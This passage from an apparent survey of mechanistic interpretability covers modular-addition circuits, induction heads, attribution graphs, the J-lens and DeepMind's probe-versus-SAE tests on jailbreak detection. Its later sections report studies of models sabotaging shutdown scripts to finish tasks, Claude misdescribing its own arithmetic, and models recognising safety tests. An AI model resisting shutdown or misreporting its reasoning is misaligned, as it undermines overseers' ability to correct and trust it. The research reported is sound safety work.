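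By then the network was turning addition into rotation. It uses several frequencies, each a whole number *k*, with ω = 2π*k*/113. For each frequency it does the following:

1. It represents *a* by cos(ω*a*) and sin(ω*a*), which together mark a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together to get the point for *a* + *b*:
 cos(ω(*a* + *b*)) = cos(ω*a*)cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*)sin(ω*b*)
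 sin(ω(*a* + *b*)) = sin(ω*a*)cos(ω*b*) + cos(ω*a*)sin(ω*b*)
3. The output layer gives every candidate answer *c* the score
 cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(ω(*a* + *b*))cos(ω*c*) + sin(ω(*a* + *b*))sin(ω*c*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the *c* that equals *a* + *b* after wrapping gets the highest score.

For 50 + 80 with *k* = 1, each number is 360/113 ≈ 3.19 degrees further round the circle than the one before, so 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9. Their angles add up to 414.2 degrees, or 54.2 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of 17. But 18 is only 3.19 degrees away and scores 0.998, so this frequency barely separates the two. With *k* = 40, the numbers wind round the circle 40 times, which puts 17 and 18 127.4 degrees apart and lowers the score of 18 to −0.61. The network adds up the scores from all its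 frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 on each.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against both the weights and the activations. The network's representations of the numbers consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and its MLP activations contain the products that step 2 needs. Performance fell to chance when they deleted those few frequencies, but improved slightly when they deleted the other 95%. A false explanation would be very unlikely to pass that test. Cherry-picking would also be difficult, because anyone can run all 12,769 sums.

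The explanation also helped the researchers understand the training. They measured how much of the network's performance came from the rotation mechanism, and found that this share had been growing gradually while the answers to unseen sums were still bad. Those answers improved suddenly only later, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers. Someone who watched only the accuracy would have thought the ability appeared all at once.

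Not even all toy models use the Fourier method, which splits numbers into frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), one of the two papers in the dispute over group operations, calls the method elegant but specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn other algorithms for the same task. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that does the sums with pictures.

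### Induction heads

A more general mechanism is the *induction head*, an attention head that continues a pattern it has already seen. Suppose a text mentions "Ottoline Finch", and "Ottoline" appears again two pages later. The model can predict "Finch" using two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Finch" also records that the previous token was "Ottoline". At the second "Ottoline", the later head, which is the induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "Finch" as the next token.

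Researchers at Anthropic worked out how induction heads work in 2021, in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. The following year, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues looked for the same heads in 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They used repeated sequences of random tokens, so that knowledge of language couldn't help, and checked whether any head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Such heads appeared in large models as well as small ones. They formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

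Deleting induction heads damaged the ability of small models without MLPs to use context. For large models, the evidence that the heads were responsible was mostly that they appeared when this ability improved, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt ran more deletion experiments on 12 language models and found that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depends mainly on a different type of head, especially in the larger models. These heads carry a summary of the task, and many of them began as induction heads earlier in training. So larger models do have induction heads, but the heads account for less of what those models can do with context than the small models suggested.

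### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied existing circuit-analysis tools to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. Chinchilla is about 600 times the size of the GPT-2 version in which the circuit for choosing between Mary and John was found. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with subjects ranging from high-school biology to professional accounting, which the model has to answer with the letter A, B, C or D. They studied only how the model gets from the right answer to the right letter, not how it knows the answer.

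Smaller models can't answer multiple-choice questions by letter. A version with 7 billion weights chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, but did somewhat better (32%) when scored on the text of the answer. The version with 70 billion weights chose the right letter 68% of the time. Researchers therefore could not have studied this behaviour in a small model of the same family, although Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions are too rare in the training data for small models to learn the format.

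Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Apart from one scaling factor, the model's score for each answer letter is the sum of the contributions from every head and MLP. The researchers calculated these contributions on 128 multiple-choice questions and found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) provided 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. When they replaced the outputs of all 45 at once with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that question's letter.

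The most interesting of the 45 are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and copy it to the output. A mechanism like that of induction heads might instead store each letter with the text of its option, find the right text and read off the letter. In a transformer, information flows only forward, and each label comes before its option's text, so the label can't contain information about that text. Lieberum and colleagues think it likely that other heads have already identified the right option and that the correct letter heads merely fetch its label. But a label can contain information about the options before it, so some of these heads may also help to work out which option is right.

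The old tools had worked without much trouble up to this point, but the explanation failed when the researchers tried to identify which features the heads match on. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, and attends where the two match best. Lieberum and colleagues found they could shrink the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads worse at this task. They guessed that these dimensions represented "Nth item in a list", and tested the guess by changing the prompts.

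Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when A, B, C and D were replaced with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. It therefore seems to represent partly position in a list and partly something specific to the letters A to D. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads hardly contributed. Lieberum and colleagues wrote the mechanism out as a short program, but warned that its variable names were only approximately correct. They expected the differences to matter for strange inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

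In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as evidence that interpretability doesn't scale. They say it took months of intensive work and that the components did worse when the format of the task changed only slightly. The components did do worse with random letters, but Hendrycks and Hiscott leave out the changes that had no effect. The study gives stronger evidence that the methods can find the right components in a large model than that researchers can describe what those components do. A safety researcher would need that description to predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar input.

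### Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Chinchilla study treated each MLP layer as a single component, although one layer can contain thousands of neurons with different jobs. Lindsey and colleagues went inside the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with *attribution graphs*, the method behind the Dallas finding. Their replacement for the MLP layers, a *cross-layer transcoder*, differs from an SAE in that each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of several later MLPs. On a given prompt, the output of each MLP becomes

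MLP output = *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + … + error

Because the error is whatever the features leave out, the replacement gives exactly the same answer as Claude on that prompt, however bad the features are. A matching answer is therefore no evidence for the graph. The researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier features and errors, so they can calculate how much each one contributes. If an earlier feature has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.4, it contributes 0.8. Software removes the weak connections, and a person groups the remaining features and labels the groups.

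One traced example is the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku computes along two paths at once. One path estimates a total somewhere in the nineties. The other uses only the last digits and has features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which lead to "ends in 5". Together the two paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is not what the graph shows.

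The second path is a form of modular addition, since the last digit of a sum wraps round at 10, but it looks like a table of memorised pairs rather than rotation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) did find rotation in three mid-sized language models, which represent numbers on a helix and add them in much the way the toy network does. Both accounts may be right, because a feature for numbers that end in 6 could be one stretch of such a helix. Which one a researcher sees would then depend on the tool they use.

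Attribution graphs have two large gaps. They don't show what the error terms consist of, even when those terms account for much of the influence on an answer. They also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did, which is nearly the whole question for the correct letter heads in Chinchilla. Reading a graph also took a researcher a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The success rate of about a quarter of prompts comes from experts who chose short prompts and had time to study them.

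### The Jacobian lens

More than a year later, some of the same people published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Instead of tracing circuits, they introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to answer the simpler question of which words a large model's activations make it likely to say.

A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose that raising one activation in a middle layer by 0.01 raises one number in the final layer by 0.03. The entry in the table is then 3. On another prompt the same change might have a smaller effect, giving an entry of 1, and the average of the two is 2. Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand prompts, over every position *t* in the text and over every later position *t′* that the change could affect:

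*J* = average of ∂(final layer at *t′*) / ∂(this layer at *t*)

This gives one table, *J*, per layer. To read an activation *h*, they calculate *Jh*, apply the model's normal output step, and list the highest-scoring words. The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect on one particular prompt. An older method, the *logit lens*, skips *J* and applies the output step directly to *h*. This works in the last few layers but gives mostly nonsense in earlier ones, because the model represents things differently there.

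The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default. The team repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some on Opus 4.6. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation along the "spider" direction with an equal amount along "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku and 70% in both Sonnet and Opus.

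Some agreement between the lens and a model's output is built in, since the lens is defined by effects on output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether the "ant" direction contained some of the "6" direction. If it did, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth. But swapping the animals took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

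They also tested whether other directions that carry the same concept would work equally well. For each hidden step, they built a direction without the lens by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They then split this direction into a combination of up to 25 lens directions, which held 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers. This is a much better control than most interpretability findings have had, because it compares the lens with an alternative that contains the same information.

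Seeing a word in the lens is not enough to conclude that the model is using it. When the prompt contained a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez). But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

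The swaps also failed often. In a broader test, the team replaced countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question. The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words had the lowest success rate. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens looks for them in the wrong place, and the data don't show which.

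Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who works for a competitor, to review the paper. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, he used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, to replicate the core claims about the lens, which he judged useful but limited. He was less convinced by the comparison with global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. An outside replication on another company's model is stronger evidence here than another experiment on Claude would be.

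*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite result on much smaller models. It compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two sizes of GPT-2, and the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Limited data may be one reason, since the testers fitted the lens on at most 150 sequences and Anthropic used a thousand prompts, though adding data had not helped so far. Models as small as GPT-2 may also do little of the silent reasoning that the lens is supposed to show. If so, the usual worry that a method will work on small models but fail on large ones is reversed for the J-lens, and a researcher who tried it first on a toy model would have discarded it.

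### Repairs to the early layers

In roughly the first third of a model, the J-lens mostly shows noise. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't rule out that the early layers contain something readable that the lens misses. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* shows that they do. To calculate a Jacobian, software works backwards through the network from the last layer, and errors can build up along the way. The R-lens changes how this backward calculation treats three kinds of operation:

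- *Normalisation* divides activations by their overall size. The R-lens treats that size as a constant.
- *SiLU*, the gate in each MLP neuron, becomes a simple multiplication by a fixed number.
- *Products* of a gate and another value would count the same influence twice, so the R-lens gives half to each.

The R-lens doesn't change how the model runs. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't until layer 14. An early "Japan" could just be an association with sushi, so the researchers also deleted the directions for intermediate answers like "Japan" on 30 questions. On nearly all the models, deleting the R-lens directions lowered accuracy much more than deleting those from the J-lens or logit lens. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash,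 which has 284 billion weights.

The J-lens's other fault is that it averages Jacobians from all positions in a text equally, though some are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a revised version, the J++ lens, in a short note in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combines these Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens changes and a filter that removes spurious words from the results. The filter would make the word lists look better even if the lens were no more accurate, so the relevant evidence is that the J++ lens finds known hidden steps more reliably than either predecessor. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

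By late November there were enough lenses that mischief (2026) published a guide to them, *the logit lens zoo*, which also points to a benchmark called WorkspaceBench. These repairs were quick partly because the code was public and the models were open, so outsiders could find the faults and fix them within months.

### Terabytes into a paragraph

Writing in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott think that the size of large models is a problem in principle, which better tools alone would not solve. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation people can work with is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation therefore has to be a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been much simpler too. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for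 recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem ages ago. Compression also drops edge cases, which are often where the risks are.

The modular addition network supports those who doubt that findings from small models carry over to large ones. Its explanation is short because the task is simple, and a programmer could replace the whole network with one line of code. There is little reason to expect such a short explanation for a model that writes sonnets and finds security holes. Even if the project of describing every neuron succeeded, the descriptions would fill many volumes.

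But the argument concerns an explanation of the whole model, and most safety questions are much narrower. To learn whether Claude used Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer Austin, researchers needed only a few groups of features on one prompt. A lens produces a new list of words for every input, including strange ones, so it doesn't have to compress the edge cases in advance. A developer can therefore apply it to a suspicious case, as Anthropic does when it audits models before release.

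The objection about edge cases still partly holds, because somebody has to find the suspicious input first. Partial explanations are also much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the J-lens shows "fake" while a model is taking a safety test, that is a reason to distrust the test. But the model may have recognised the test even if no such word appears, because the basic J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the lens directions account for less than 10% of the variation in a model's activations.

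Anthropic's priorities have moved somewhat towards the critics' position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying representations spread over many neurons instead of tracing individual circuits. The J-lens is closer to that approach than to the one used in the Chinchilla study.

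### Mice and language models

People who study toy models often hear that their results may not apply to language models. Some respond with the example of Judah Folkman, a cancer researcher who cured mice in the 1990s with drugs that stopped tumours from growing blood vessels. When a reporter asked what this meant for cancer patients, Folkman replied that he could probably help if you were a mouse with cancer. Drugs based on the same idea now treat many people, and nobody would have found them by starting with patients.

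Studying small models to understand large ones is like testing drugs in mice. Mice are useful because they share so much of our biology, but most drugs that work in mice fail in people. Similarly, a network that only adds numbers has the same kinds of layers as a language model but was not trained on language. Mechanisms that follow from the architecture, such as moving information from one position to another, should therefore carry over better than mechanisms that follow from the task. Induction heads and modular addition roughly fit this pattern.

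Toy models are also useful even if their findings don't carry over to large models, because researchers know the right answer and can check their methods against it. For example, the two-activation network made the misleading patch easy to see, and the artificial data with known features revealed failures in sparse autoencoders.

Basic concepts have transferred best from small models to large ones. Researchers studying Chinchilla and Claude found it useful to think of features as directions, the residual stream as a shared channel, and some attention heads as fetching information. Superposition is the exception, because its importance is now disputed, at least for neurons.

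The tools mostly carried over too, but with drawbacks. Activation patching worked on a model with 70 billion weights much as it had on one with 117 million. Replacing the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku took 30 million features, and even then the graphs were informative on only a minority of prompts. The lenses take much less work to read and seem to improve as models get larger, but they only list words and don't show how the model computed them.

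Specific findings have the weakest record of carrying over to larger models. Induction heads appeared in every larger model that Olsson and colleagues examined, but their role in learning from examples was smaller than it first seemed. Rotation appears in some language models, while the graph for 36 + 59 shows something closer to a lookup table. The account of the correct letter heads failed even within the same model when the labels changed. A circuit found in a small model is therefore a reasonable first guess about a large one, but researchers need to test it there before relying on it.

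## Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A method can run on a large model and still be less useful there than a simpler one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and released a large open collection of them, Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, in which linear probes, one of the field's least compute-intensive tools, outperformed SAEs. This was one reason the team gave SAEs lower priority and later turned towards proxy tasks.

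### Detecting harmful requests

The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as ambitious as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about, that could be scored objectively, and where SAEs might do better than other methods. They chose detecting harmful requests from chatbot users, even when the request includes a *jailbreak*, which is text meant to get round a model's refusals. A request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied.

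The harmful training prompts came from the HarmBench benchmark and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks to the harmful prompts, such as a request to play a character in a coming-of-age show. They also turned some alarming prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A detector that only looked for alarming words would wrongly flag these prompts as harmful.

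The most important test used *out-of-distribution* data, which differ systematically from the training data. Its 3,850 prompts came from other collections and included jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that weren't in the training data. A real monitor also encounters jailbreaks it wasn't trained on, because people keep inventing new ones.

The team trained two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion weights. The linear probe could use every activation at one layer, while the SAE probe could use only the strengths of 1 to 50 dictionary entries. Each probe's score was the chance that it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

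The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and over 0.99 on out-of-distribution ones. A probe that used a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data well. A probe that used about 20 entries was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on out-of-distribution ones.

The SAEs may have done worse because they had not been trained on real chatbot conversations, but further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction *â* instead of the original activations *a*. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, which means roughly one more mistake in every 20 comparisons. The SAE therefore fails to reconstruct some of the information that the linear probe used on unfamiliar prompts.

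### Why the team had expected SAEs to win

A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data: noise, which is specific to the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold throughout one dataset but not elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe did well on new prompts similar to the training data, so noise wasn't the problem. The team concluded that SAE probes were worse at distinguishing the true signal from spurious correlations.

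The DeepMind researchers had expected the opposite because they assumed that harmful intent was a combination of a few simple concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have an entry or a small cluster of entries for each. A probe limited to a few entries would then have to rely on the concepts that matter, while a linear probe could also use incidental patterns in thousands of activations.

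Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, perhaps because it depends on the values of the people who labelled the data. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some. It may also represent spurious patterns as cleanly as real ones, so that limiting the number of entries gives no protection against them. The team suspects a mixture of these. If the first explanation is right, even a perfect SAE would struggle with this task, while under the second, better SAEs could still match the simpler methods.

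SAEs also helped the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best entries for separating the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks. The team looked at the data and found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which could no longer learn the wrong pattern, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

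### The same comparison on 113 datasets

Detecting harmful intent might have been an unlucky choice of task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

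They imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They then added SAE probes to the practitioner's options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. This can happen because a method may do best in validation by luck, and each added method is another chance for that to happen.

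They also tried four harder conditions in which they thought SAEs might have an advantage:

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 1,024 training examples down to 2 | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | From 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels changed at random | No average gain |
| Shifted data | New languages, altered names and harder examples, on 8 datasets | Often worse than a linear probe |

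One of the shifted datasets shows how an SAE entry can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and one entry was labelled "mentions of living rooms". Used as a probe, it scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The entry was not active on the French phrase. The label was accurate for the English text, but a reader would expect it to cover mentions in French too.

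Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. They used each entry's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried Anthropic's approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes did best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the other probes were still limited to the last token. When they added a non-SAE probe that also used the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%.

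*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports results that had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post. The researchers wanted SAEs to win, but promising results repeatedly turned out to be misleading. Each time they looked hard for a better baseline, the SAEs' advantage disappeared.

One result does favour SAEs. In a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, an SAE entry that seemed to detect bad grammar often didn't match the labels. Many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of all the labels. An ordinary probe also suggested that some labels were wrong. But on the sentences whose labels differed from the majority vote, the single SAE entry was considerably more accurate than the probe. This is probably because the SAE had learned the entry without using those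 labels, so their errors couldn't distort it.

### Whether a question has an answer

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) is less favourable to linear probes. The researchers tried to tell from Gemma 2's activations whether a question could be answered. An unanswerable prompt might give values for *n* and *u* and then ask for *n* × *t*. They trained the probes mainly on questions about short passages of text, then tested them on four other kinds of question.

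On the familiar kind of question, the linear probe was right about 90% of the time and the best single SAE entry about 80%. On the other kinds, neither was reliably better. Some SAE entries did well on questions about celebrities' ages, where the linear probe did badly, but the leading entries did badly on yes-or-no questions.

The dictionary contained good entries for several of the new kinds of question, but the search on the original data hadn't selected them. To find these entries, Heindrich and colleagues needed labelled examples of the new questions. Anyone with such examples can also train a linear probe on them, so the good entries are little practical help unless someone finds a better way to choose them. Adding more entries to the SAE probe improved it on familiar questions but didn't make it better than the best single entry on unfamiliar ones.

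Later work has mostly supported the negative findings. Korznikov and colleagues took the growing number of such results as the starting point for their random-baseline study, and found that partly random dictionaries did nearly as well as trained ones on sparse probing. Shone and Dunlap's detectors, built from single neurons, usually performed worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's team mentions one study that found SAEs better at detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

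### Whether these were fair tests

Sam Marks thinks the harmful-intent task was a poor choice. His standard in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* was that the problem should be one nobody can solve without interpretability, but ordinary machine learning can already detect harmful requests, given enough labelled examples. So the task isn't the kind for which he recommends interpretability, where nobody can tell whether an output is right or collect examples that separate good behaviour from bad.

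In a public exchange with Nanda, Marks also argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. In his view, they might not, so even an SAE that found exactly the concepts a model uses might not produce better probes. He doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier, because nobody has to understand the direction it found. He took the result to show that this task had little need for interpretability of any kind.

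Marks would accept a test where someone reads the labels of the SAE entries and removes the irrelevant ones, as in his SHIFT method. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this. They had a language model rank eight entries by relevance to the task, warning it about the coming change in the data. On two of the three datasets, keeping only the most relevant entry raised the out-of-distribution score, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drops in score when the data changed.

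Smith and colleagues accept part of the objection and say they are no longer sure even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But Nanda replied to Marks that harmful intent is a concept safety teams need, and that a large gap between the two methods suggests SAEs had failed to isolate it. The team also based its decision on more than one task. SAEs had done poorly at removing dangerous knowledge from models and at steering them, and most of their successes were on rather contrived problems. Nanda argued that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses shouldn't be so hard to find.

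These experiments show fairly clearly that someone who has labelled examples and wants a detector should start with a linear probe. They provide much less evidence about problems without labelled examples. In DeepMind's own experiment, the person who noticed the question-mark entry used the SAE to find such a problem, one nobody had thought to look for, but the final comparison did not count this.

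### Proxy tasks and simple methods

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's December 2025 post about its move away from reverse-engineering, recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then find a proxy task that measures progress towards it. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model.

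The team mainly argues that researchers easily fool themselves, and its main example is its own work on SAEs. For months it had measured progress by how accurately an SAE with a given sparsity could reconstruct activations. The numbers improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what an SAE with less error could do. The team thinks it learned far more from trying to detect harmful requests. A proxy task can also test understanding directly, such as by having a researcher predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving the user, then make the change.

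The second part of the approach is to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, linear probes and steering vectors, and to use more complex methods only when these fail. For instance, when Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as SAEs.

SAEs are still useful in this approach for *unsupervised discovery*, which means finding things that nobody thought to look for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post came out, Nanda called them "pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses about an unexplained behaviour. He said they do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The team credits SAEs with the discovery that models represent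 whether they know facts about a particular person or thing.

The team is warier of toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 small, and specially built model organisms. These differ so much from frontier models that a researcher may spend months on a quirk that exists nowhere else. The team doesn't rule out such projects, but wants a stronger case for what they would help with and a better task to test it. Much of the research on the circuit for John and Mary would have to meet this higher standard. A model organism can meet it when it has a specific flaw relevant to safety. One of the team's examples of a good proxy task is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have planted in a model.

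### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

The team's favourite example of starting simple is an investigation that needed no access to the model's internals. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Some people took this as a sign that models want to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's best models.

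Gemini had to fetch maths problems one at a time by running a command, then submit all its answers at the end. When it fetched the third problem, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut it down. Running the command again would therefore prevent it from submitting its answers. The researchers counted it as complying only if it ran the command immediately. Saving its work first or trying to disable the shutdown script counted as failure.

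They read what Gemini had written in its reasoning after the warning. Whenever it failed to comply after being told in advance to allow a shutdown, it had written that it needed to finish the task or at least avoid losing its progress. This suggested that it didn't know which instruction came first, so the researchers changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times:

| What Gemini was told | Complied immediately |
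|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate under the same conditions is probably below about 0.3%. The clearer instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

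The researchers took their hypothesis from the model's written reasoning, but the effect of changing the instructions is better evidence for it. A model's account of its own thinking can be wrong, as when Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school. Here the researchers could check the account by acting on it, and they got a useful answer without an SAE, a probe or a circuit, which would have taken a lot of resources to apply to a model of that size.

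The researchers acknowledge several limits to this answer. Gemini often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, so it may not have believed the threat. It may also have had a mild preference for survival that was too weak to override a clear instruction. Google DeepMind concludes only that this experiment is too ambiguous to be good evidence of such a preference. Palisade's researchers say they never claimed there was one, and agree that the behaviour came largely from a drive to complete the task.

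One reader objected that "ambiguous instructions" was the wrong explanation for Gemini's behaviour. Gemini had reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, and a model could reach the same conclusion about almost any goal. People have worried about this kind of reasoning for decades, and developers can't write instructions against every harmful action it might lead to. Nanda replied that reasoning about one assigned task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation. The experiment can't settle this argument, because both sides would expect a sufficiently clear instruction to work.

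It is also unclear how well the solution works with other prompts and models. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade reports that its clearer instructions reduced but didn't eliminate resistance in OpenAI's models. DeepMind also found Palisade's wording less effective than DeepMind's own. A larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Clarity mattered there too, but the models were less likely to obey when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, and ambiguity alone doesn't obviously explain this.

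### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every model that lies more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could differ from the real goal, and to replace it when it does. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't include a way to notice the difference. The real goal usually concerns future models, so researchers can't check the proxy against it.

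A proxy task can also become too easy. The linear probe scored nearly perfectly on unfamiliar jailbreaks, so a better method could hardly score higher. The score also doesn't measure how well the probe would work against someone who knew about it and was trying to evade it.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks that asking in advance how research will have an impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would make possible, especially before developing them. Ngo worries that much of AI safety has settled for small improvements and no longer tries to understand intelligence. He considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than some of this work, but still a step in that direction.

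Others replied to Ngo that most progress comes from small improvements. The team concedes that he may be right about where the biggest discoveries come from, and its members disagree about how much open-ended work the field should do. They want some researchers to do it, but think that too many already prefer it. Their compromise is to explore freely for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then look for a task that shows whether the discovery is real. Jack Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic made the steering vector that DeepMind's team admires, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. This somewhat supports Ngo, since it suggests that even the team's favourite success depended on a good deal of unplanned exploration.

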